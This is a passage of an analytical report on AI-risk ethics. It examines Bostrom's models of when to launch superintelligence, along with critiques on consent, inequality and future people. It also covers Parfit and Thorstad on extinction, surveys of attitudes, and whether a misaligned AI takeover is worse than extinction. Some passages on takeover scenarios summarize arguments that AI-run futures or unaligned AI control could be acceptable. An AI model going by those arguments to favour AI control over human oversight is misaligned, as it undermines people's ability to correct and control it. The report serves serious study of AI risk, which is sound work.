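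Extra years might also matter less to someone who already has many. Bostrom models this by raising the number of years to the power of 0.74, drawing on estimates from health economics. A life of 1,400 years is then about 14 times as good as one of 40 years.

The table shows how these adjustments change the now-or-never limits. Most of the figures are calculated here from Bostrom's assumptions and don't appear in his paper.

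| Adjustment | Limit if people would live 60 years | Limit if they would live 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 15% | 44% |
| Diminishing returns | 26% | 93% |
| Both | 11% | 35% |
| Both, and life is twice as good after launch | 47% | 61% |

Discounting has the larger effect, but the adjustment for diminishing returns may be too small. Bostrom says few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. A power of 0.74 implies that people would refuse that bet but accept the same bet with a 39% chance of death. Presumably few people would accept that one either.

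In the timing models, discounting usually lengthens the wait before launch, because it shrinks the value of the distant years that a launch could add. It can shorten the wait if life after it would be much better, since impatient people also want the better years to start soon.

### When a catastrophe leaves survivors

In his simple model, Bostrom assumes that a failed launch kills everyone. Greenblatt's death share for a takeover is only about 50%, so the following extension, which is not in Bostrom's paper, relaxes this assumption.

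Let x now be the chance of a takeover, and suppose that it kills half of humanity. If the survivors keep the 40 years they would have had anyway, a takeover leaves an average of 20 years per person. In the 60-year case, launching raises life expectancy when

60(1 − x) + 20x > 40, so 40x < 20 and x < 50%.

If the survivors' years are as bad as normal years are good, they count as −20 instead:

60(1 − x) − 20x > 40, so 80x < 20 and x < 25%.

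With 1,400 years in place of 60, the same two calculations give 1,360/1,380 = 98.6% and 1,360/1,420 = 95.8%. Both are close to the original limit of 97.1%, because 40 years, good or bad, is very little compared with 1,400.

That changes if the AI also extends the survivors' lives, as the last two rows show.

| What a takeover does | Limit in the 60-year case | Limit in the 1,400-year case |
|---|---|---|
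| Kills everyone | 33% | 97.1% |
| Kills half; the rest have 40 normal years | 50% | 98.6% |
| Kills half; the rest have 40 years as bad as normal ones are good | 25% | 95.8% |
| Kills half; the rest have 60 or 1,400 normal years | 67% | No limit |
| Kills half; the rest have 60 or 1,400 years as bad as normal ones are good | 22% | 65% |

Bostrom says that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%, because it is far from certain that everyone would die. If half of humanity died, the survivors would need to live at least 80 more good years each, on average, for this to hold. Bostrom would have to assume that a misaligned AI spares them and gives them much of the medicine that people hoped to get from an aligned one.

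If launching without a takeover would add only 20 years to life expectancy, the decision to launch can depend on how survivors of a takeover would be treated. Suppose that launching carries a 35% risk of takeover, which is Shlegeris's estimate of the chance of takeover within ten years, and that a takeover kills half of humanity. Launching would raise life expectancy from 40 to 46 years if the survivors lived normally, but lower it to the equivalent of 32 if their lives were as bad as normal ones are good. If people could instead expect 1,400 years without a takeover, launching would be better than never launching under both assumptions about survivors.

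### Killing 97% to help 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that his simple model would then justify a monstrous deal, in which a launch is certain to kill 97% of people and the other 3% live 1,400 years. That averages 42 years per person, more than the 40 they would have without a launch.

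The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer this deal to a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the surviving 3% could have children. So someone who finds the deal horrible should find the gamble even worse.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy goes up, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it ignores distribution and diminishing returns. He also suggested that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology progress, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

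Diminishing returns don't separate the two cases, because if organisers choose the 3% by lot, every individual faces the same odds in the deal as in the gamble. Inequality does separate them, since everybody shares the same fate in the gamble. The distinction between killing people and letting technology progress is less convincing, because somebody would have to launch the superintelligence, knowing the risk. Bostrom is right that a rise in life expectancy doesn't make a risk acceptable, but that means we can't use his limits to determine how much risk anyone may impose on others.

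### Consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström similarly objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss whether people would have to agree to a launch, as a patient must agree to surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

His earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), opens with a simpler case. A taxi driver offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing you and your two closest relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. The example supports the claim that the driver has to ask the passengers better than the claim that a 1% risk is too high, because they would gain only five minutes, while Bostrom's patient might gain centuries.

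Another critic said that the surgery analogy left no place for the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice no matter who makes it. He also expects the decision to come from processes that are not "maximally legitimate". His reply is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection. Even a majority vote would force the risk on billions of people who had voted against it, and an unelected company would have a much weaker claim to do so.

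Häggström also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models maximise. He predicts that people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. The December 2025 poll about the meaning of "doom" provides a little evidence, though only five to seven people answered. The median answer for the lowest probability of doom that would make developing AGI unacceptable was 1%. The pollster's own limit was 80%, partly because they thought that people who had lost control would still get help with problems such as poverty and ageing.

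In Bostrom's simple model, a limit of 1% would mean expecting superintelligence to add only about five months to a 40-year life expectancy. It seems more likely that people who choose such a low limit care about something the model leaves out, such as consent or humanity's survival.

### Who would gain

An average also hides conflicts between people. Suppose a successful launch would give everyone 20 more years. Someone with five years left should accept a risk of up to 1 − 5/25 = 80%, but someone with 60 years left should accept only 1 − 60/80 = 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore shorten the best wait.

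Bostrom also considers the view that a life is more or less complete at 70 and later years add little. This view has the opposite result and makes the best wait much longer, because the old have little to gain and the young could lose most of a full life. He thinks the view is plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

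His models also give the longer life to everyone who survives the launch. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours. But if a tenth of humanity got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 years. The limit would then be 1 − 40/176 = 77%, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Bostrom treats most questions about who benefits as outside his paper's scope.

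### Future people

Bostrom's omission of future people surprised many readers, because his earlier work helped to found longtermism. Häggström accuses him of preparing an excuse. If critics attack the case for speed, Häggström argues, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies, while other people keep quoting his conclusions as advice.

In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that it makes sense to study the parts separately. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. A critic predicted that people would carelessly quote the paper to support acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

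Even modest concern for future people changes the results a lot. One commenter recalculated Bostrom's waiting times on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for later generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. The wait was at least four years in every case the commenter calculated.

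This happens because life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum, so people who wait somewhat longer than is best for themselves lose little of it but greatly reduce the chance of extinction. Someone who gives even moderate weight to both existing and future people should therefore choose a wait much closer to what future people would want than Bostrom's tables suggest.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

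A successful launch would add far fewer years of life if people could get very long lives another way. Bostrom models a breakthrough that cuts the annual death rate to one in 1,400 after AGI is built but before it is deployed. In one of his scenarios with a 50% initial risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pause is 15 years.

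A commenter objected that Bostrom models the speed of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom gave no probability in his reply. He said that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that longevity research has been slow so far and that very few people sign up to be frozen.

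The effect on the simple limit is easy to calculate. If there is a 10% chance that people now alive will get 1,400 years without superintelligence, their life expectancy without a launch is

0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years,

and the limit falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, the limit is 49%. AI systems weaker than superintelligence might produce such treatments, and Bostrom mentions this possibility as another reason to pause as late as possible, after those systems have had time to help.

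## Whether extinction is worse than the deaths it contains

Counting deaths or lost years treats human extinction as eight billion separate losses. Many philosophers think this leaves out most of what is bad about extinction, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

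With eight billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and extinction kills only 80 million more. Parfit's conclusion therefore depends on the future, and it needs five premises, some of which he leaves unstated:

1. The 80 million survivors of the 99% war would rebuild civilisation.
2. If everyone died, nothing of similar value would take humanity's place.
3. Humanity would otherwise last a very long time. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, but civilisation is only a few thousand years old.
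4. That long future would be good on the whole.
5. It is bad if good lives or great achievements never come about, even though nobody is there to miss them.

Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and extinction would prevent nearly all of it. Other people care less about total happiness than about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future.

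If the world's population stayed at eight billion for the next billion years, and each person lived for 80 years, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives. That is more than 12 million times the death toll of a war that killed 99% of people alive today.

The first premise matters more than it seems to. If the survivors had only an even chance of rebuilding, the 99% war would destroy half of the expected future, and the two differences would be about equal. With a 90% chance, going from the 99% war to extinction would be about nine times as bad as the 99% war itself. The second difference is "very much greater" only if the survivors would be almost certain to rebuild.

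### Do people who never exist lose anything?

The person-affecting view rejects the fifth premise. In a later talk, Parfit stated two principles behind it: an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one, and an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one. These imply that it wouldn't be wrong for everybody to choose to have no children and so end human history. He called the principles "deeply mistaken", though not obviously false.

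Derek Parfit's best argument against person-affecting views, which hold that a choice is wrong only if it is worse for someone, concerns policies that change who is born. Suppose a government chooses a risky energy policy that causes a fatal accident in three hundred years. By then the policy has affected who met whom and when they had children, so the victims would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the choice wasn't worse for any of them, but most people would still think it was wrong.

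This is a good argument against the two principles, but it doesn't establish that a larger number of happy people is better. Someone could want future people to live well without caring how many there are. The utilitarian alternative has its own problem, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. If only total happiness matters, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit admitted he had not found a theory that avoids all these problems.

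Some people who see no value in creating happy lives still care about the far future. In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) hosted a debate about whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the futures in which "we" survive. One participant saw no value in ensuring that future beings exist, but still wanted to give those beings priority because an astronomical number of them could be well or badly off if there is no extinction.

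### Would the future be good?

A longer future can contain more harm as well as more good. JKM (2026), in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, guesses that humanity has done more harm than good so far because of factory farming, and worries that people could spread factory farming to other planets or create digital minds that suffer. Participants in Tremlett's debate disagreed about whether the future is good or bad on average. One called it positive but "not robustly so", and another thought it was bad on its current path, so preventing extinction would make things worse.

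The pessimists have a reasonable point about the present, but both they and the optimists have less evidence about the distant future. Nobody knows, for example, whether people will still farm animals in a thousand years. Someone who thinks the future has a 55% chance of being good and a 45% chance of being equally bad should value it at a tenth of what a certainly good future would be worth. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, that is still a lot. Doubts about the fourth premise therefore make little difference to the argument until they make the expected value negative, at which point they reverse it. People who give suffering much more weight than happiness will reach that point sooner.

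### Thorstad's argument from continuing risk

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the third premise. He accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count and that the future would be good. But if the risk of extinction is high this century and stays high, humanity probably doesn't have a long future to lose.

His simplest model gives each century a value v and a constant risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

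v × (1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, this is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later risks. If humanity gets through the century, it will have had one century and can expect v(1 − r)/r more, which makes v/r in total. The cut raises the chance of getting through by f × r, so its value is

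f × r × v/r = f × v.

Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one extra century, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%, because the level of risk cancels out.

If eight billion people are alive at any time and each lives 80 years, four centuries contain 40 billion lives. That is about five times the death toll of Parfit's 99% war, instead of 12 million times. So Thorstad's model preserves Parfit's ranking but removes the enormous numbers that made extinction seem incomparably worse than any other disaster.

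The model is deliberately simple, and Thorstad tries several changes to it. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the value of the present century. The last row is this report's own example, which assumes the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one.

| Assumption about the future | Risk is 20% this century | Risk is 0.2% this century |
|---|---|---|
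| Every century has the same value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The hundredth century is 100 times as valuable as this one | 0.5 | 50 |
| The hundredth century is 10,000 times as valuable | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| Constant value, but the risk soon becomes tiny | 200 | 2 |

In the two rows with growing value, a high risk makes prevention less valuable because the high risk continues. Only in the last row does a greater present danger make prevention more valuable. That row represents the "time of perils" hypothesis, which comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that new technology endangers a civilisation for a while, and that civilisations that survive this period become much safer.

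Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported, and the risk would have to fall very far. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, which disagrees with him overall, calculates that even a 0.001% risk per thousand years leaves humanity only a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. The length of the dangerous period also matters. If the 20% risk continued for five centuries before falling to 0.01%, the 200 in the table would become 82. Thorstad's argument is strongest against people who expect a very dangerous century but can't explain why later ones would be safe.

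### What people say about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by asking people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying.

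The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and have a long future. In the last, humanity would have a future without war, crime or sadness unless everyone died. The table shows how many people thought the step to extinction was the greater one.

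| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people say. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless prompted to consider them. The zebra results support this, although the effect of sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

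The utopian version is weaker evidence that people agree with Parfit on reflection. It guarantees both a wonderful future and humanity's recovery from the 80% catastrophe, which the plain version leaves open. In the plain version, anyone who doubted that the survivors would recover had a good reason to find the first step worse. In a separate survey, 183 Americans were asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was close to the midpoint of the scale, so the public doesn't clearly accept Parfit's fifth premise in its utilitarian form.

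Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ran five studies on how much priority people give to preventing human extinction (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*). The studies included 2,147 people, 143 in China and the rest in the United States. About two-thirds of those asked said extinction within about a century would be bad, and 7–9% said it would be good. The reasons Americans found strongest included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying.

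In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% for prevention to be society's highest priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15% and 40%. But the answers depended on the question. When Americans were asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

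Two experiments tried to change these priorities. In one, participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the chance of extinction that they would require, from a median of 20% to 9.5%, but they did not give prevention significantly higher priority relative to issues such as healthcare. In the other, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value reduced people's median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5% but also left their priorities unchanged.

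The researchers suggest these priorities may be relatively fixed. They are also easier to defend than they look, at least for someone who counts only people now alive. A 5% chance of extinction this century averages out to four million expected deaths a year, while about 62 million people die every year now. Such a person could reasonably put healthcare first, though not if they also gave full weight to 10¹⁷ future lives.

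### Why an AI takeover is a different case

Parfit's second premise is that nothing of similar value would replace humanity. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no one to build another civilisation, at least for millions of years, but an AI takeover that did so would leave AIs in charge, probably with the means to spread into space.

MacAskill made this point in May 2026, in a comment on Hutchinson's article. He thinks that AI "still takes to the stars" in essentially all the cases where it disempowers humanity, so AI safety is about who guides the long-term future rather than whether there is one. He puts the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, and the chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation at over 50%. He accepts that the second figure should be lower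 because it is hard to know which events would have predictable effects, but not by enough to change his conclusion.

Taking the figures as exact, a 1% chance of losing all of the future's value is as bad in expectation as a 50% chance of losing an average of 2% of it. So MacAskill's conclusion holds unless the events he has in mind matter very little or their good and bad effects nearly cancel out.

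The 1% is easier to question. One reader asked whether it accounted for someone creating mirror life before AGI. Mirror life means organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. An AI might also kill everyone and then break down because nobody was left to maintain it. MacAskill answers some of these cases by arguing that another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable, but this is a guess based on the only known case of such a species evolving.

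In Tremlett's debate, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt similarly said that existential risk from AI is almost entirely about the value of futures in which "we" survive, even if all humans die. Tremlett had defined "we" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AIs. One participant disliked this definition so much that he ignored it when voting. Tremlett then suggested counting a takeover by unconscious AIs as extinction and a takeover by morally valuable AIs as survival. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagree about what is valuable would then disagree about whether extinction had happened.

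For a longtermist who accepts MacAskill's argument, killing the survivors of a takeover adds little to the long-term loss. Suppose that AIs give humans a billionth of all resources forever and do nothing worthwhile with the rest. If value is proportional to resources, the takeover has already destroyed 99.9999999% of the future's value, and extinction would destroy the remaining billionth. Extinction could still be a far greater loss than eight billion deaths, because if the universe could support 10³⁰ human lives, that billionth would be worth 10²¹ of them.

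### Is extinction the only lasting effect we can predict?

Hutchinson gives the best reason to keep giving extinction special weight, which is that extinction is permanent. The effects of most attempts to change the world disappear within years or centuries, and it seems extremely hard to influence what happens in trillions of years. A dictatorship may fall, and the values people instil in their institutions may not last.

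She has doubts about this. AGI might make dictators immortal, perhaps as uploads, which would remove one of the main ways dictatorships have ended. But AGI would also bring a lot of new technology, which has often upset the balance of power. She also accepts that preventing extinction this decade makes no lasting difference if humanity dies out a few decades later.

Other readers of her article developed both points. Ben Millwood argued that preventing extinction has a huge long-term effect only if the risk later becomes permanently low. People often expect space settlement to achieve this, because no single disaster could then reach everyone. But if settlement protects people this way, it might also protect their ideas and social structures. Another reader thought the values of the first missions to other galaxies would probably persist. Hutchinson answered that later, faster probes could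 overtake those missions.

Her argument works well for asteroids and plagues. It gives less reason to treat extinction after an AI takeover as special, because if AIs can keep power indefinitely, humans have permanently lost control whether or not they die. Whether the takeover would last is much easier to predict than how good or bad the AIs' future would be.

### What a future run by misaligned AI would be worth

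If a future controlled by AIs would be nearly worthless, a takeover is about as bad in the long run as the end of all intelligent life. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) describes both misaligned takeover and human extinction as "roughly zero-value" futures. The usual reason is that AIs with strange goals might not be conscious and would fill space with things that nobody has reason to value.

Other people think the AIs' own lives or achievements could be valuable. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that a total utilitarian has no reason to care whether AIs share human preferences, and should mainly ask whether unaligned AIs would be less likely than the alternatives to be conscious or to create conscious beings. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, goes further and calls the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.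 He would be happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would be happy to give it to human children who didn't share his exact values. In another online debate, one participant judged a future with unaligned AIs built tomorrow to be 15% as valuable as one with aligned AIs built tomorrow.

Greenblatt replied that *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* misses the key considerations for a utilitarian who cares about scale. One reason to expect a large difference between human-run and AI-run futures is that trying to create happiness should produce much more of it than creating it by accident. Suppose a human-run future devotes a tenth of its resources to making lives as good as possible, and this creates 100 times as much happiness per unit of resources as leaving it to arise as a side effect. If an AI-run future has happy minds only as a side effect, in a hundredth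 of its industry, the human-run future contains 1,000 times as much happiness. These numbers are invented, and the ratio would be much smaller if humans devoted almost nothing to making lives as good as possible.

An AI-run future could also be worse than nothing if it contained vast amounts of suffering. So could a human-run one, since a human who seized power might be unusually cruel. Tom Davidson's *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* points out that people vary enormously in morality, and that ruthless people are more likely to take over. Davidson adds that a ruler with unlimited wealth would have fewer reasons to mistreat others. In JKM's summary, Davidson argues that current AIs are much nicer than humans. JKM warns that AIs that are nice in training may not be nice after a takeover.

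The table compares these views. The 15 comes from the online debate, and the other values are illustrations.

| View of an AI-run future | Its value, if a human-run future is worth 100 | Which is worse in the long run? |
|---|---|---|
| As good as a human-run one | 100 | A war that ends all intelligent life |
| Partly good | 15 | The war, but only slightly |
| Worthless | 0 | Equally bad |
| Full of suffering | −50 | An AI takeover |

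The values leave out deaths among people now alive, and they depend on how much of the best possible future humans would achieve. One reader of Hutchinson's article distinguished "easygoing" views, on which most futures with flourishing people are nearly as good as possible, from "fussy" views, on which nearly all futures miss most of the possible value. On a fussy view, even a future run by humans might be close to worthless compared with the best one, and choosing between humans and AIs would matter less than improving the future under either.

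JKM thinks longtermists, despite claiming to be impartial, are biased towards humans and have therefore underrated AI-run futures. In JKM's view, they put too much emphasis on human survival, human control and aligning AI with human values. One commenter replied that he was happy with the bias and didn't think it was hidden. He suggested having one school of thought that favours humans and another that tries to be completely impartial. JKM was disappointed and asked who could be impartial if effective altruists couldn't.

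The charge is fair against anyone who assumes that a future must be worthless because humans don't run it, but it doesn't refute people who have compared human and AI futures and expect AIs to create less happiness, knowledge or beauty. It also isn't obviously wrong to care especially about one's own species, as people do about their families and cultures. Someone who does will see a large difference between a takeover that leaves a few million humans alive and one that leaves none, however happy the AIs are. For that person, extinction is much worse than the deaths it contains, but for a reason that an impartial longtermist would reject.

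### Extinction as a hazard rate

Economists usually handle these questions by combining a risk of extinction with a measure of human welfare. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, represent extinction as a hazard rate m(t), which is the risk per year at time t if humanity has survived until then. The probability of surviving until time t is

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds),

and the area under this curve is humanity's expected lifespan. With a constant hazard m, the expected lifespan is 1/m. Thorstad's 20% per century corresponds to a hazard of about 0.22% a year, or a lifespan of about 450 years.

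The curve has a different shape for each way that AI could cause extinction. If an AI in control cares nothing for people, M falls to zero immediately. If the AI neglects something people need, such as breathable air, but still needs it too, M stays at 1 until a new technology lets the AI do without it, and then falls to zero. If the side effects of economic growth slowly become more dangerous, the hazard rises over time. In one version, with 30% annual growth, the hazard rises by 0.03 percentage points every year, and the expected lifespan is about 72 years.

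Growiec and Prettner then calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction that a planner would accept for 30% annual growth instead of 1.75%. With a discount rate of 3%, that risk is 45% if welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, but only 0.28% if the benefit of extra consumption diminishes somewhat faster. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) In the second case welfare has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth can't make up for much risk of extinction.

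This case for caution doesn't depend on Parfit's billion years, because at a 3% discount rate, welfare a thousand years from now counts for about a ten-trillionth as much as welfare today. The model also counts only human welfare, so an AI civilisation that outlived humanity would add nothing to the total, however well its members lived.

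## Which decisions change with the severity weighting

Changing the death share, or giving extinction more weight, changes the estimate of how bad a takeover would be, but it doesn't necessarily give someone a reason to act differently. In the notes for Redwood Research that contain his 50% estimate, Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about deaths shouldn't change people's actions much on typical worldviews. He counts quite large differences as moderate, such as expecting a takeover to kill 25% of people instead of 90%, or putting the chance of extinction given takeover at 10% instead of 90%.

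The claim holds well for someone deciding whether to work against takeover at all, but it fails for some choices between remedies, including for people who care only about the number of deaths.

### Whether to oppose takeover at all

Suppose that an AI takeover is 10% likely. Expected deaths are 200 million if a takeover would kill 25% of people, and 720 million if it would kill 90%. Even the lower figure is more than three years of deaths from all causes worldwide, so anyone who would work on the problem at 720 million would probably also work on it at 200 million. Christiano similarly said in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that the probability of billions of deaths is unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, so the exact figure makes little difference to how much he cares about AI risk.

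People who care mainly about the long-run future have another reason to agree. Suppose that human extinction would destroy all of the future's value, and that a takeover with survivors would destroy 90% of it. The expected loss from a takeover is then 91% if extinction is 10% likely and 99% if it is 90% likely, a small difference. But if a takeover with survivors would destroy none of the value, the expected losses are 10% and 90%. Greenblatt's claim therefore depends on losing control being very bad even if people survive. He thinks it is, because a takeover would probably make the future much less good.

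The claim is weaker when the options are close in value. Take a donor who counts only deaths and is considering a $100 million project that would lower the chance of takeover by one in 100,000. If a takeover would kill 25% of people, the project saves 20,000 lives in expectation at $5,000 each, roughly what the best global health charities spend to save a life. If it would kill 90%, the project saves 72,000 lives at about $1,400 each. The donor should be indifferent between the project and the charities in the first case and fund the project in the second. In practice, nobody can measure an effect of one in 100,000, and uncertainty about what the project achieves would probably be much larger than the 3.6-fold difference between the two cases.

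The share of people a takeover would kill also affects how much takeover risk is worth accepting in return for longer lives, especially if the gain in lifespan would be small.

### Two invented programmes

Now suppose that a funder can afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. Takeover is 10% likely. If it happens, there is a 25% chance of extinction, and otherwise 35% of people die. (These two conditional figures are Greenblatt's, and the rest of the example is invented.)

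- Programme X halves the chance of takeover, to 5%.
- Programme Y leaves the chance of takeover alone but cuts the chance of extinction given takeover to 5%.

Without either programme, the death share is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) = 51.25%. With Y, it falls to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.35) = 38.25%. The expected deaths that each programme averts, as a share of humanity, are

X: 0.05 × 51.25% = 2.56%, and

Y: 0.10 × (51.25% − 38.25%) = 1.30%.

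| | Programme X | Programme Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths averted | 205 million | 104 million |
| Fall in the chance of extinction | 1.25 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Fall in the chance that humans lose control | 5 percentage points | None |

X saves about twice as many lives, but Y prevents extinction more often. To choose between them, the funder needs two severity weights. Let W be the extra badness of extinction, over and above the deaths and the loss of control, and let L be the badness of losing control. Both are in units of world populations, so W = 1 means that extinction is as bad as another eight billion deaths. L applies to every takeover, whether or not anyone survives it. The programmes are then worth

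X: 0.0256 + 0.0125W + 0.05L, and

Y: 0.0130 + 0.02W.

Y is better only if 0.0075W is greater than 0.0126 + 0.05L, which means

W > 1.7 + 6.7L.

For someone who counts only deaths, W and L are both zero, and X is clearly better.

Someone who puts extinction first and doesn't mind losing control should choose Y once W exceeds 1.7. Anyone who accepts Parfit's view of extinction will set W far above that. Even then, Y is never more than 1.6 times as good as X, because X also prevents a lot of extinctions.

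Someone who puts control first should nearly always choose X. If losing control is as bad as the death of everyone now alive, L is 1 and W would have to exceed 8.4. If L is 10, W would have to exceed 68. The pollster in *Quick polls on AGI doom* seems to hold a view of this kind. They count it as doom if an AI takes control bloodlessly and gently prevents humans from settling space, even if human welfare rises rapidly, because they think the future would lose much of its expected value. Most respondents to *Quick polls on AGI doom* may have a lower L, since they didn't count disempowerment as doom. (People can of course think that something is very bad without calling it doom.)

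### Why most longtermists should choose X

Longtermists won't necessarily prefer Y, even though they care so much about extinction, because the number of future lives at stake can increase L as well as W.

Suppose human extinction would destroy long-run value V, and a takeover with survivors would destroy a fraction k of that value. Then L = kV and W = (1 − k)V. The condition above then implies that X is better if k is more than about 13%, no matter how large V is. A longtermist should therefore choose Y only if human survivors would preserve at least about 87% of what extinction would destroy, even though AIs controlled nearly everything.

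Few longtermist views meet this condition. If AIs would do nothing worthwhile with the universe and leave humans a billionth of it, k is almost 100%. If an AI-run future would be as good as a human-run one, neither extinction nor a loss of control destroys much long-run value, so the choice depends on the deaths and X is again better. People have the best reason to choose Y if they care specifically about the survival of the human species and think a small human population under AI control would preserve most of what matters about it.

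The case for X over Y is also stronger if survivors are treated badly, because everyone Y saves would live in a world that AIs control. Leaving W and L aside, if survivors keep only half of the value of their remaining lives, Y's benefit falls from 1.3% of humanity to 0.65%, while X's rises from 2.6% to 3.8% because X also prevents the mistreatment. If survivors' lives would be worse than death, Y does harm by this measure.

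A difference in cost could easily matter more than any of this. If Y cost less than half as much as X, it would save more lives per dollar, and someone who counted only deaths should fund it first.

### Where the death estimate reverses the choice

X saves more lives in the example partly because extinction given takeover is only 25% likely. The table shows expected deaths at the two probabilities Greenblatt mentions, if Y still cuts the probability to 5%.

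| Extinction given takeover | Deaths X averts | Deaths Y averts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 166 million | 26 million |
| 25% | 205 million | 104 million |
| 90% | 374 million | 442 million |

The programmes save the same number of people if the chance that a takeover causes extinction is about 64%. So two people who agree that only deaths matter, and who agree on the chance of takeover, should fund different programmes if one puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the other at 90%. Greenblatt's claim doesn't hold for this choice.

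The example favors Y, since cutting a 90% chance to 5% is presumably much harder than cutting a 10% chance to 5%. If Y instead removed four-fifths of the extinction risk in each case, it would save no more lives than X even at 90%. And if extinction gets no extra weight, X is better in every row of the table with an L of only 0.17, which treats losing control as no worse than 1.4 billion deaths. Greenblatt can reasonably reply that typical worldviews include at least that much concern for control. His claim is weakest for people who would be content to live under AIs that let them live.

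### A disaster that leaves humans in control

We can use the same weights to compare a takeover with a disaster unrelated to AI. Suppose the disaster is also 10% likely and would kill 60% of people, after which the survivors recover and run their own affairs. Its expected deaths are 6% of humanity, or 480 million people, compared with 5.1%, or 410 million, for the takeover. Someone who counts only deaths should worry more about the disaster.

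With the weights included, the expected losses are

takeover: 0.05125 + 0.025W + 0.1L, and

disaster: 0.06.

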